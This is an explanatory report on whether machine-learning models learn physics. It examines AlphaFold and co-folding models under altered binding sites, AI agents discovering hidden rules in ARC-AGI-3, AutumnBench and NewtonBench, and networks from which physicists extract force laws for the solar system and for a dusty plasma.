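For seven more proteins, at least one fold was probably absent from the training data. In about 280,000 further predictions, AlphaFold found both folds for only one of these proteins. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute some of the earlier successes to memorised structures. The drop from 35% to one in seven is weak evidence by itself, because a method with a true success rate of 35% would succeed on at most one of seven proteins about a quarter of the time. AlphaFold's failure to identify the lower-energy fold is stronger evidence that it lacks an accurate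 energy function.

This is consistent with the decoy results. Many decoys are badly wrong, so a rough score is enough to reject them. But two real folds of the same protein can differ in energy by only a few kilocalories per mole, and both look like normal proteins. AlphaFold may therefore have learned a score that is good enough to identify plausible folds but not to compare two of them reliably.

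### Binding sites altered to prevent binding

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts the structure of a protein together with other molecules, such as drugs. Researchers call this co-folding, and they call the smaller molecule that binds to the protein a ligand. On a standard test set, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms of its measured position about 81% of the time, or 93% when given the binding pocket. AutoDock Vina, a physics-based docking program, did so about 60% of the time when given the pocket.

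In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether predictions from AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 would reflect it if binding became impossible. They intervened by changing proteins and ligands in ways that should prevent binding.

Their main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the 11 residues nearest the ATP in three ways. The first version changed them all to glycine, the smallest residue, which removed most of the attractions between those residues and the ATP. The second changed them all to phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and filled the pocket. The third changed each residue to one with very different size and polarity. In separate tests, they altered the molecules that bind to the proteins. They gave ATP a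 positive charge, and for another protein they added methyl groups to glucose, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds.

They also ran physical simulations to estimate how likely each ligand was to stay in its pocket.

| Change | Simulated chance of being bound | Predictions of the learned models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, unchanged | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket residues changed to glycine | 42% | All four kept it there |
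| Changed to phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept it fully inside; the others still favoured the pocket |
| Changed to dissimilar residues | 0% | ATP generally stayed in the original site |
| ATP given a charge of +1 | 0% | Little change in any model |
| ATP given a charge of +3 | 0% | Two moved it partly out; two hardly moved it |
| Glucose, unchanged | 91% | All four found the site |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 81% | Chai-1 moved it out; the others hardly moved it |
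| Glucose with five methyl groups | 0% | Boltz-1 kept it close to the site; the others moved it out |

Some of these results are less damaging than they first appear. Keeping ATP in the glycine pocket was reasonable, because ATP was also there 42% of the time in the simulation. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding correctly to the first methyl group, but the glucose should usually have stayed, according to their own simulation.

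The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue results are harder to excuse. Several predictions put atoms on top of one another, which is impossible under any theory of binding. The models learned from complexes that exist, so they may have had few examples of a ligand that does not bind, but they could still have moved the ligand elsewhere on the surface or reported low confidence.

Masters and colleagues then applied the three changes to 285 complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the originals. After the changes, it still put the ligand in the same place in 42% to 52%. The problem is therefore common, even when confidence is high.

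They attribute this to how little the inputs change. Replacing 11 residues in a chain of about 300 hardly affects the search for related proteins, so the network receives almost the same alignment and templates as before. The network seems to give this evidence too much weight compared with the atoms in the pocket. The partial responses to charge and to methyl groups suggest that the models have learned something about the interactions, but not enough to override a familiar pattern.

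### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

If a model relies on familiar patterns, it should become less accurate as complexes become less like its training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested this in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025). Their dataset, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They scored each complex by how closely its pocket and its ligand's position resembled those in the training data.

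According to Apheris' *Co-Folding AI*, a prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and its contacts with the protein were largely right. The success rate fell almost in a straight line as similarity decreased, to about 20% for the least similar complexes. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the test, has 76 complexes in its lowest similarity group and 477 in its highest. With 76 complexes, a measured rate of 20% could be off by about nine percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the whole decline.

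The decline resembles the early weather models' trouble with record heat, but it could have other causes. Unfamiliar complexes may include more loosely held ligands, which are hard for any method to predict. Testing a physical method on the same complexes would help separate the two explanations.

Masters and colleagues chose a second protein, MEK1, because its complex was not in any model's training data. Three of the four models again kept the ligand in the ruined pocket. But MEK1's complex scored about 46 out of 100 for similarity, so it was not very unfamiliar.

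### Newer models and independent tests

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* gives some support to co-folding. Mac1 is part of a coronavirus protein and a possible drug target. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 placed the ligands more accurately than a physics-based docking program. AlphaFold 3 was sometimes right even about ligands very different from those in its training data, and memorised ligands can't explain these successes. But all the complexes involve one well-studied protein, so the study tests new molecules more than new binding pockets.

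A review published with *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* notes that the learned models missed rare changes in the protein's shape. The physical program was also better than the learned models at choosing which untested molecules to try first.

Drug designers also want to know how strongly a molecule binds. At CASP16, predictions of binding strength had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of just 0.42, so they put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving competitors the measured structures did not help, so errors in placing the molecule weren't the main problem.

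Boltz-2, released in 2025, predicts binding strength as well as structure. Its developers reported that it approached the accuracy of free energy perturbation, the leading simulation method for predicting binding strength, with less than a thousandth of the computation. Reviewers of the Mac1 study judged that its evidence on binding strength favoured co-folding for known ligands. But the study included no large-scale comparison with free energy perturbation, so it doesn't confirm the developers' main claim.

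Other models predict a range of shapes for a protein instead of one. Sarah Lewis and colleagues at Microsoft published one such model, BioEmu, in 2025. They trained it on measured structures, protein stability experiments and more than 200 milliseconds of simulation, and reported errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole in the relative free energies of different shapes. The training data include information about how common each shape is, which addresses the weakness that the fold-switching proteins exposed.

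Competitors still did poorly at predicting several shapes in CASP16, an independent assessment held before BioEmu was published. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and competitors predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one. For a flexible link between two parts of a protein, none of 35 entries closely matched both kinds of experimental data.

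More training data may improve predictions for unfamiliar drugs without any change in method. The Iranian broadcaster IRIB, relaying a report in *Nature*, says drug companies trained a version of OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their private structures and found it much more accurate than models trained only on public data. Such an improvement would be useful in practice, but it would also be expected if the network were mainly filling gaps between known examples.

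### What physical simulation can still answer

AlphaFold is far more useful than simulation for predicting the final shape of an ordinary protein. It usually takes minutes on a graphics chip. A similar chip can simulate very roughly a microsecond of a small protein's motion per day, so simulating a millisecond would take almost three years. AlphaFold's speed also allows wide coverage. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that researchers have added nearly two million predicted complexes to AlphaFold's public database.

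Simulations are also approximate. They calculate the forces between atoms using formulas called force fields, whose constants researchers fit to experiments and quantum calculations. The simulations Masters and colleagues used as a check are therefore strong evidence when a pocket is completely blocked, but weaker evidence about the difference between a 61% and a 42% chance of binding.

An energy formula is also of limited help if the candidate structures are poor. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked general-purpose coding agents to predict CASP16 structures without using other neural networks. The best agent, Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to protein databases and 24.1 without. When the agents had two attempts to choose between, Rosetta and a traditional force field picked the better one barely more often than chance.

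Simulation has the advantage that researchers can use it to study conditions nobody has observed. They can raise the temperature, change the acidity of the water or introduce a mutation, and the same force field applies. In free energy perturbation, for example, software gradually turns one drug molecule into another, both in the protein's pocket and in water. The difference between the two results shows which drug binds more strongly. Errors of about 1 kilocalorie per mole are typical, equivalent to a factor of about five in binding strength. The method needs a good starting structure, which AlphaFold can often supply.

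Mutations show the difference between learning patterns and modelling physics. Suppose a protein's folded state is favoured by 5 kilocalories per mole and a mutation reduces its stability by 6. The unfolded state is now favoured by 1, and only about one molecule in six will be folded at any moment. A simulation can estimate that loss of stability, but AlphaFold will often return the original fold because changing one residue hardly affects the sequence alignment it uses.

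AlphaFold also doesn't predict the route by which a protein folds. Some researchers have suggested that the unexpected structures it predicts are intermediate stages of folding, but Chakravarty and colleagues found evidence against this for a protein called RfaH. AlphaFold confidently predicted a hybrid of RfaH's two folds, and part of that hybrid differed in structure from the intermediate seen in experiments.

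*Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) presents FoldScape, a learned model intended to fill this gap, and checks it against five public collections of molecular dynamics data. Agreement with those collections would show that a network can reproduce simulated folding with much less computation. Researchers would have to test both the network and the simulations against measured intermediates like RfaH's to show that the network describes real folding better.

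## Agents that must work out the rules of an unfamiliar world

In the protein studies, it was hard to tell knowledge of physics from memory of known structures. The same doubt applies to a language model that can state Newton's law, since it has read the law many times. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing a world with its own rules and putting an AI agent in it. No textbook contains these rules, so the agent has to work them out. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can check the agent's answer exactly, which meteorologists can't do for the atmosphere. The researchers can also give people the same task.

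Most agents in these tests are general language models. Unlike the orbit transformer, which learned by changing its internal numbers, they keep the same internal numbers throughout a test. Any model they form of the new world must therefore be in the text and reasoning they carry from one turn to the next, and they may have only a few dozen observations to work from.

### A game without instructions

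ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click a cell, and the game waits for each action. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. In one public game, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or turns coloured bars, and the player has to discover this and then work out what the bars are for. Later levels combine the rules already learned with new ones.

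According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. There are 25 public games, 55 that the foundation uses to test companies' models, and 55 that it keeps for its own competition. The public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to describe such games.

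The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If people need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, its score for that level is

(h/a)².

An agent that needs twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero, and a level it finishes in fewer actions than people can score up to 115%, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths in a five-level game. Suppose people need 20 actions on every level, and an agent finishes the first in 20, the second in 40 and the third in 100, then gets stuck on the fourth. It scores (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 4%)/15, or 10.8%, for the game.

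The human standard is higher than the average tester's performance. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it, which is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. The number h is the median for those who completed the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

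### The results in 2026

An agent needs software, called a harness, to show the model each frame and send back its chosen action. The harness also controls how much of the past the model can see. The table gives the main results, with the games and harness used for each.

| Reported | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | private | standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | private | standard | 7.8% |
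| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | private | standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | private | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | private | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The March score was extremely low. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. Six months later, the best score with the same harness was 62.7%.

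TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison most people saw, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used two different harnesses. TNW had published the same comparison without that caveat.

Later claims of high scores add little evidence. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. The company is reporting on its own product, so the score needs independent confirmation. It also probably comes from the public games, because the foundation doesn't release the others for general use. High scores on the public games are easy to get. The foundation published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves.

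### Why the harness mattered so much

After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, OpenAI investigated and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 frames would fill that space, and some levels take about 50 actions.

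OpenAI then changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced old parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, the model scored nearly three times as high and produced about a sixth as much text.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports testing Astra in two setups. In the standard harness, where Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write, its score rose from 17.5% with low reasoning effort to 62.7% with the maximum. With OpenAI's context management, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

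The results with reasoning turned off are the most informative. Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other, a gap that discarded reasoning can't easily explain because there should have been little to discard. The way the harnesses handle long histories probably accounts for much of it. Under either explanation, Astra could work out the rules of nearly all the games, and the standard harness also tested how well it could write notes to itself.

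ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every company's model alike and that a truly general system should cope with it. This is a good reason to use the 62.7% when comparing models. But the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure for judging whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules as well as people can.

### What a high score shows about an internal model

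An agent can get a low score by searching, without much understanding. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the picture and trying as many of them as it could. But Astra, with OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. An agent can't do this by trying everything, so Astra must have predicted the effects of most actions before taking them.

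Its notes also show part of the model it was using. For the game with the coloured bars, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" meant three planned changes to the bars with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the positions of the controls and the current state of the level. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote small simulators. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it then saw. These explicit models are closer to scientific models than anything inside the orbit transformer, because a person can read them. However, outsiders cannot see the reasoning that the higher-scoring harness preserved.

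An agent can win a game by learning only the rules that matter for winning, so it could be wrong about what happens when two guards collide and never find out. A theorem discussed in a later section links success across many goals to an internal predictive model, but each of these levels has a single goal.

Companies could also have trained their models on games that resemble these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this may have happened with the foundation's two earlier tests. A developer can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think may be an example, because it used the tests' own numbering of colours although its instructions hadn't mentioned it. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to reduce this problem, but OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't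 rule out that Astra trained on similar games.

The rise since March may also overstate how much better models have become at finding rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) copied the logic of five public games into text as closely as possible, so that players no longer had to read a grid. On the text versions, a Gemini model needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, although the medians were nearly equal at 24 and 23. This suggests some of the original difficulty lay in seeing the patterns.

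*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a better harness. But that harness let the model process past frames with code, which could have done some of the visual processing for it. The harness also didn't help at all on another game. Five games and an imperfect translation are not enough to settle how much of the difficulty was visual.

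### Exploring first, then answering questions

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test that asks more directly what an agent has learned. Their protocol, WorldTest, has two phases. The agent first explores a world with no goal and no reward, for as long as it likes, and can reset the world to its starting state. It then faces a changed version of that world in which it has to achieve something. In their notation,

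τ: (M, ξ) → (M′, R, H),

where M is the original world, M′ the changed one, R the scoring rule and H the number of steps allowed. The agent knows in advance what kind of change τ makes, but not the details ξ, such as the goal or the moment when a rule will change. It therefore has to learn how the world works in general.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, with three kinds of question about each. Suppose clicking in one world drops water, and a plant grows by one cell whenever water touches it.

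- For a hidden-frame question, the agent watches a sequence with parts covered up and chooses which of six pictures belongs in the last frame. It has to work out how tall the plant is behind the cover.
- For a changed-rule question, the plant might stop responding to water at some point. The agent has to name the first step at which events depart from the old rules. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for one that is too early.
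- For a planning question, it has to grow the plants into a given shape, without resetting.

An agent that had only memorised a winning sequence of clicks would fail at least the first two.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than all five in every world and on every kind of question, and came close to perfect scores.

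The comparison favours people, though. The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, while each model had a single attempt. On questions marked right or wrong, the human score is full marks if at least five of the 20 people succeed. The researchers chose this method because many recruits made little effort. It gives a reasonable picture of what an attentive person can do, but the gap between a model and a typical participant must be smaller than the reported gap.

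More expensive models generally did better. In 25 of the 43 worlds, the average score rose with each step up in cost across the five models. Warrier and colleagues take the other 18 worlds as a sign that extra computation doesn't fix the models' reasoning problems. This is a weak argument, since a world falls into that group even if only a single model scored below a cheaper one.

### How people and models experimented

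The clearest difference was in the use of resets, which let an experimenter repeat a trial and change one thing. People reset every world at least once. Claude used no resets in 31 of the 43 worlds, and the other models used none in three to eight worlds.

People also used resets more systematically. On a measure of how closely the actions after a reset repeated those before it, where 1 is an exact repetition, people averaged 0.637 and the models between 0.188 and 0.360. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were testing hypotheses, while the models treated clicks and key presses as the only actions they could learn from. They say they haven't shown that resetting caused the better scores.

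Their comparison of resets and waiting is less convincing. Each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while the two together made up less than 7% of any model's. These shares count distinct actions, so ten resets count the same as one, and clicking on many different cells lowers the share of resets and waiting. The game also ran in real time for people, so they waited automatically whenever they did nothing, while a model had to choose to wait.

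The second difference was in revising inferred rules. Models often detected that what they observed in the test contradicted the rules they had inferred, but still answered according to those rules. This was most common on hidden-frame questions.

There appear to be no published AutumnBench results for 2026 models. Given Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, the gap may have closed, at least in deterministic worlds. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent notices that a rule has changed, and its games are deterministic, whereas the same action can have different results in 17 of AutumnBench's worlds.

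### Finding an altered law of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) moved the test closer to science. The researchers took 12 real laws of physics and changed their mathematical form, for example by turning a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication. They adjusted the units of the constants to keep the equations consistent. A language model has to discover the resulting 108 altered laws by running experiments, in which it chooses the inputs and the software returns the result.

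Suppose the law of gravitation becomes F = Km₁m₂/r³, so that the force falls with the cube of the distance, with K = 6 in suitable units. An agent might run these five experiments.

| m₁ | m₂ | r | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

An agent relying on memory would expect a force of 1.5 in the second experiment, since Newton's law divides the force by four when the distance doubles. Here the force falls by a factor of eight, which is 2³. The first two results don't establish an inverse-cube law, because a force that shrinks eightfold with each additional unit of distance would also fit them. That rule predicts 0.09 in the third experiment, while an inverse-cube law predicts 0.22. The last two experiments show that the force is proportional to each mass.

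In the harder tasks, the law is part of a larger system and the agent never observes the force directly. If it could observe only the first body's acceleration, for example, that body's mass would seem to have no effect, because a = F/m₁ and the mass cancels out. The agent is given the system's other equations and must use them to work out the force. Each altered law appears in three settings (alone, in a simple system and in a complex one), for a total of 324 tasks.

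The table gives the percentage of answers whose formula has the right form, whatever the values of the constants. The first three rows come from Zheng and colleagues. The last three come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and are for a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Model | Easy law, alone | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
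|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 3.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.7 | 7.4 | 37.7 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 94.4 | 12.5 | 66.5 |

Models trained to reason at length did far better than those that weren't, such as GPT-4.1. All of them had more trouble when the law was hidden in a complex system.

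The 2026 models in the table are small and cheap, so their scores don't show what Astra or the largest Claude models could do. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, scores about as well as Google's best model did a year earlier. The two studies may also have run their agents differently, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Zheng and colleagues added random measurement errors to the results that GPT-5-mini received, and even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, reduced its accuracy by 12–16%. Noise that small would hardly change the numbers in the gravity example, and the cube would still be obvious. For laws like that one, the data were good enough, so the fault must lie in how the model used them. As the noise increased, the model found the right formula less often, but its formulas predicted new results about as well as before, so a test of predictions alone would have missed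 the decline.

Access to a programming tool raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9%, mostly by doing its arithmetic, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50.6% to 40.9%. The stronger models used code largely to fit curves, and Zheng and colleagues think this led them to settle on the first formula that fitted fairly well. Once Gemini 2.5 Flash had the tool, phrases such as "what if" became rarer in its reasoning relative to phrases such as "verify". Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only a correlation.

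### Keeping a record of what the evidence says

Yu, Feng and colleagues examined why agents fail at these tasks. In about a quarter of its failures on NewtonBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recognised that a result contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis, a weakness that AutumnBench had revealed a year earlier. Even more often, it made claims that its own data didn't support.

Their remedy is a program that makes the agent keep a written record. For every hypothesis so far, the record shows which experiments support it, conflict with it or are irrelevant to it, and how confident the agent currently is in it. The agent proposes four new hypotheses at a time, picks one, and has to review the whole record before it submits an answer. With this program, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on NewtonBench rose from 46.6% to 60.9%, and Muse Glimmer's from 66.5% to 72.1%. Failures to revise a belief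 fell from 15.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's runs to 9.5%. As with ARC-AGI-3, poor record-keeping caused some of the failures that looked like poor reasoning.

The method helped less when the agent wasn't told what to measure. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier tests for listing the relevant variables in advance, since finding them is a large part of science. In its invented worlds, an agent releases test particles, takes noisy measurements of their paths, and must give a law of motion and explain the mechanism in words. With the written record, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 15.2% of the time on a single attempt and 36.4% when it had three. The error in its predicted paths fell from 0.121 to 0.012, but its explanations scored slightly worse, falling from 0.539 to 0.506.

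### From invented worlds to the real one

These tests measure how well an agent decides what to try in an invented world. The earlier cases in this report could not measure this, because the orbit transformer and the weather models learned from data that people had already collected. The best agents can now find simple hidden rules from less experience than a typical person needs. That ability would be valuable in a laboratory, and two years ago it was reasonable to doubt that language models had it.

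These tests are weaker evidence about whether AI can go beyond human science. The ARC Prize Foundation dropped any game that fewer than two of its ten testers could finish, so every rule in the collection is one that ordinary people can find in about 20 minutes. A perfect score shows that a system can find such rules quickly, but the filter would have excluded anything as hard to discover as quantum mechanics. NewtonBench's laws are small changes to known equations, so an agent has a good chance of finding them by starting from the familiar law and varying it.

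Experiments in these worlds are also free, instant and repeatable. An agent can double one mass and hold everything else fixed, whereas a biologist who changes one gene usually changes other things too. Measurements in most of these worlds are exact. GPT-5-mini's trouble with very slight noise suggests that this exactness matters a great deal, though nobody seems to have repeated the noise test on the strongest current models.

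The agent also knows that some formula connects the quantities listed in NewtonBench, so it can keep searching until it finds one. Scientists have no such assurance, because the question may be badly posed, nobody may have measured the important variable, or the system may follow no short formula, as seems to be true of protein folding.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) offers a way to measure how much this matters. It has 118 problems from six disciplines that use real scientific data, and matching simulators that follow invented laws similar in form to the published ones. An agent can experiment in the simulators but has to work with fixed data in the real cases. If the agents that do best in the simulators also do best on the real data, skill in invented worlds is a useful guide to skill in science. A large drop in performance from the simulators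 to the real data would be harder to interpret because it could have several causes: the real data are noisy, agents can't run new experiments, and the published law used as the standard may be only approximately right.

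## Learned models turned into equations people can read

The agents in the last section were asked to write formulas. A network trained only to predict doesn't produce one, but researchers can sometimes extract one from it. They can then test the formula far outside the training data and combine it with other theories, as they do with Newton's law. So far, researchers have mostly recovered known laws this way. In one laboratory experiment, though, physicists used a network they could interpret, and the forces it learned contradict accepted theory.

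### Searching for a formula

Programs that look for laws in data go back at least to BACON, which Pat Langley described in 1977. Their main difficulty is the number of candidate equations. With ten symbols (variables, constants and operations), there are a trillion strings of twelve symbols, and most of them are useless.

Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, used a neural network to shorten the search for a formula. Their program fits a network to the data, then tests whether the network's output has a simplifying property. For example, if the output stays the same whenever x and y increase by equal amounts, the formula must depend on x and y only through x − y, so the program can replace the two variables with one. It found all 100 equations from the textbook *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier software found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark generated the data from these equations,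 so a short formula was certain to exist.

### Gravity from the motions of the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, ran the search on one part of a trained network instead of on the data. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every half hour over 30 years, and worked in four steps.

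1. They constrained the network. Each body had one adjustable number, which served as its mass. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network calculated a force from the masses and relative position. The software gave the other body the opposite force, added up the forces on each body and divided by its mass to get an acceleration.
2. They trained the network to match the true accelerations. Training adjusted the masses along with the network's other internal numbers.
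3. They isolated the small network that calculated the forces and recorded its output for 500 pairs of bodies at random moments.
4. They ran symbolic regression on those 500 outputs. The program combined the masses, coordinates and distance by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tried more than a hundred million formulas and favoured those whose extra length brought a large gain in accuracy.

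The formula with the best score was

**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, since dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves a strength of 1/r².

Lemos and colleagues then replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies such as Venus, which has no moon to pull on. The planets' masses couldn't be worked out from the orbit transformer's data for much the same reason. The network's predicted orbits drifted after several months. With the new masses, the formula's orbits were as good over three years as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

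The formula was more accurate than the network it came from because the network had small errors everywhere that no short formula could reproduce. The formula also applies to galaxies, while the network is reliable only at the distances in its training data.

But the physicists had supplied much of the theory. They assumed that acceleration is force divided by mass, that the forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite, that forces add up, and that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction. The network and the search only had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. Lemos and colleagues say the method would not have worked without such assumptions.

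The "real observations" were also partly the output of a physical model. The positions came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements, so the search was partly recovering the law that NASA had used to produce its input. Weather networks similarly learn from analyses that a physical model helped to make. The data did include the pull of planets and moons on one another, which all the orbit transformer studies left out.

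### Unexpected forces in a dusty plasma

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, leaving charged ions. When dust floats in a plasma, as it does in Saturn's rings, each grain collects a negative charge and repels the others. Physicists have approximate formulas for these forces, but no exact law for a flowing plasma.

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied a small version of this system at Emory University. They floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon plasma above a metal electrode. A magnet under the spheres made the ions swirl, which kept the spheres moving past one another. A sheet of laser light swept up and down while a fast camera took pictures, and software turned the pictures into three-dimensional paths.

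They divided the horizontal acceleration of each sphere into three parts and trained a separate neural network for each:

acceleration = forces from the other spheres + force from the surroundings − drag × velocity.

The network for the forces between spheres took as inputs their horizontal distance, their heights, and each sphere's average height. The average height stood in for size, because heavier spheres float lower.

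| | Solar system | Dusty plasma |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is force divided by mass | assumed | assumed |
| Forces act between pairs and add up | assumed | assumed |
| Forces on a pair are equal and opposite | assumed | left open |
| How force changes with distance | learned | learned |
| Masses | learned in training | calculated from the learned forces |
| Final formula | found by symbolic regression | known formula, fitted by physicists |

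The team had to leave the third row open, because networks with the design used for the solar system could not have represented the forces between these spheres. Ions stream down past the spheres and gather in a positively charged wake below each one, which attracts any sphere that sits lower. The lower sphere still repels the upper one, so the two forces can even point the same way. Newton's third law still holds overall, because the ions carry the missing momentum. Physicists expected this asymmetry, but the team used the networks to measure it for individual pairs at different heights and distances.

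Together, the networks explained between 99.1% and 99.6% of the variation in acceleration in parts of the recordings left out of training. The forces they learned differed from theory in two ways.

The first disagreement was about how quickly the force fades. For two spheres at the same height, the usual formula is

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ),

where ρ is the distance between them, A depends on their charges and λ is the screening length, which is larger when the force reaches further. The usual assumption is that λ depends only on the plasma. Yu and colleagues found that it was larger for larger spheres and varied by almost a factor of three.

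They also found that charge did not grow with mass as the standard theory predicts. In that theory, charge is proportional to diameter, and so to mass to the power 1/3. The fitted powers ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. Under the theory, a sphere with four times the mass of another should have about 1.6 times the charge, but the fitted powers give 1.5 to 3.0 times.

### How the physicists checked the result

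A good fit to the total acceleration doesn't show that each of the three parts is right. A network could wrongly give every pair of spheres an extra repulsion proportional to the distance between them. The extra push on each sphere would then be proportional to its distance from the centre of the group. If the centre stayed still, a false inward force from the surroundings could cancel this push exactly, and the predictions would not change.

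Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each sphere's mass twice, using different networks. The drag network gives a diameter, since drag in a thin gas is inversely proportional to diameter. For example, at a pressure of 1 pascal, a drag of 0.95 per second means a diameter of 12.8 micrometres. Given the density of the plastic, a sphere of that size has a mass of about 1.7 billionths of a gram. The interaction network gives relative masses, because equal and opposite forces accelerate a heavier sphere less. The two sets of masses agreed closely.

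They also simulated spheres that obeyed the standard rule for charge and had a single screening length. The method recovered the masses and charges correctly, so it doesn't seem to cause the discrepancy in charge by itself. However, the simulated wakes shortened the fitted screening length, λ, by 35%, which shows that λ partly describes the wake and not only the plasma.

I would trust the masses and the uneven forces most, and the new rule for charge least.

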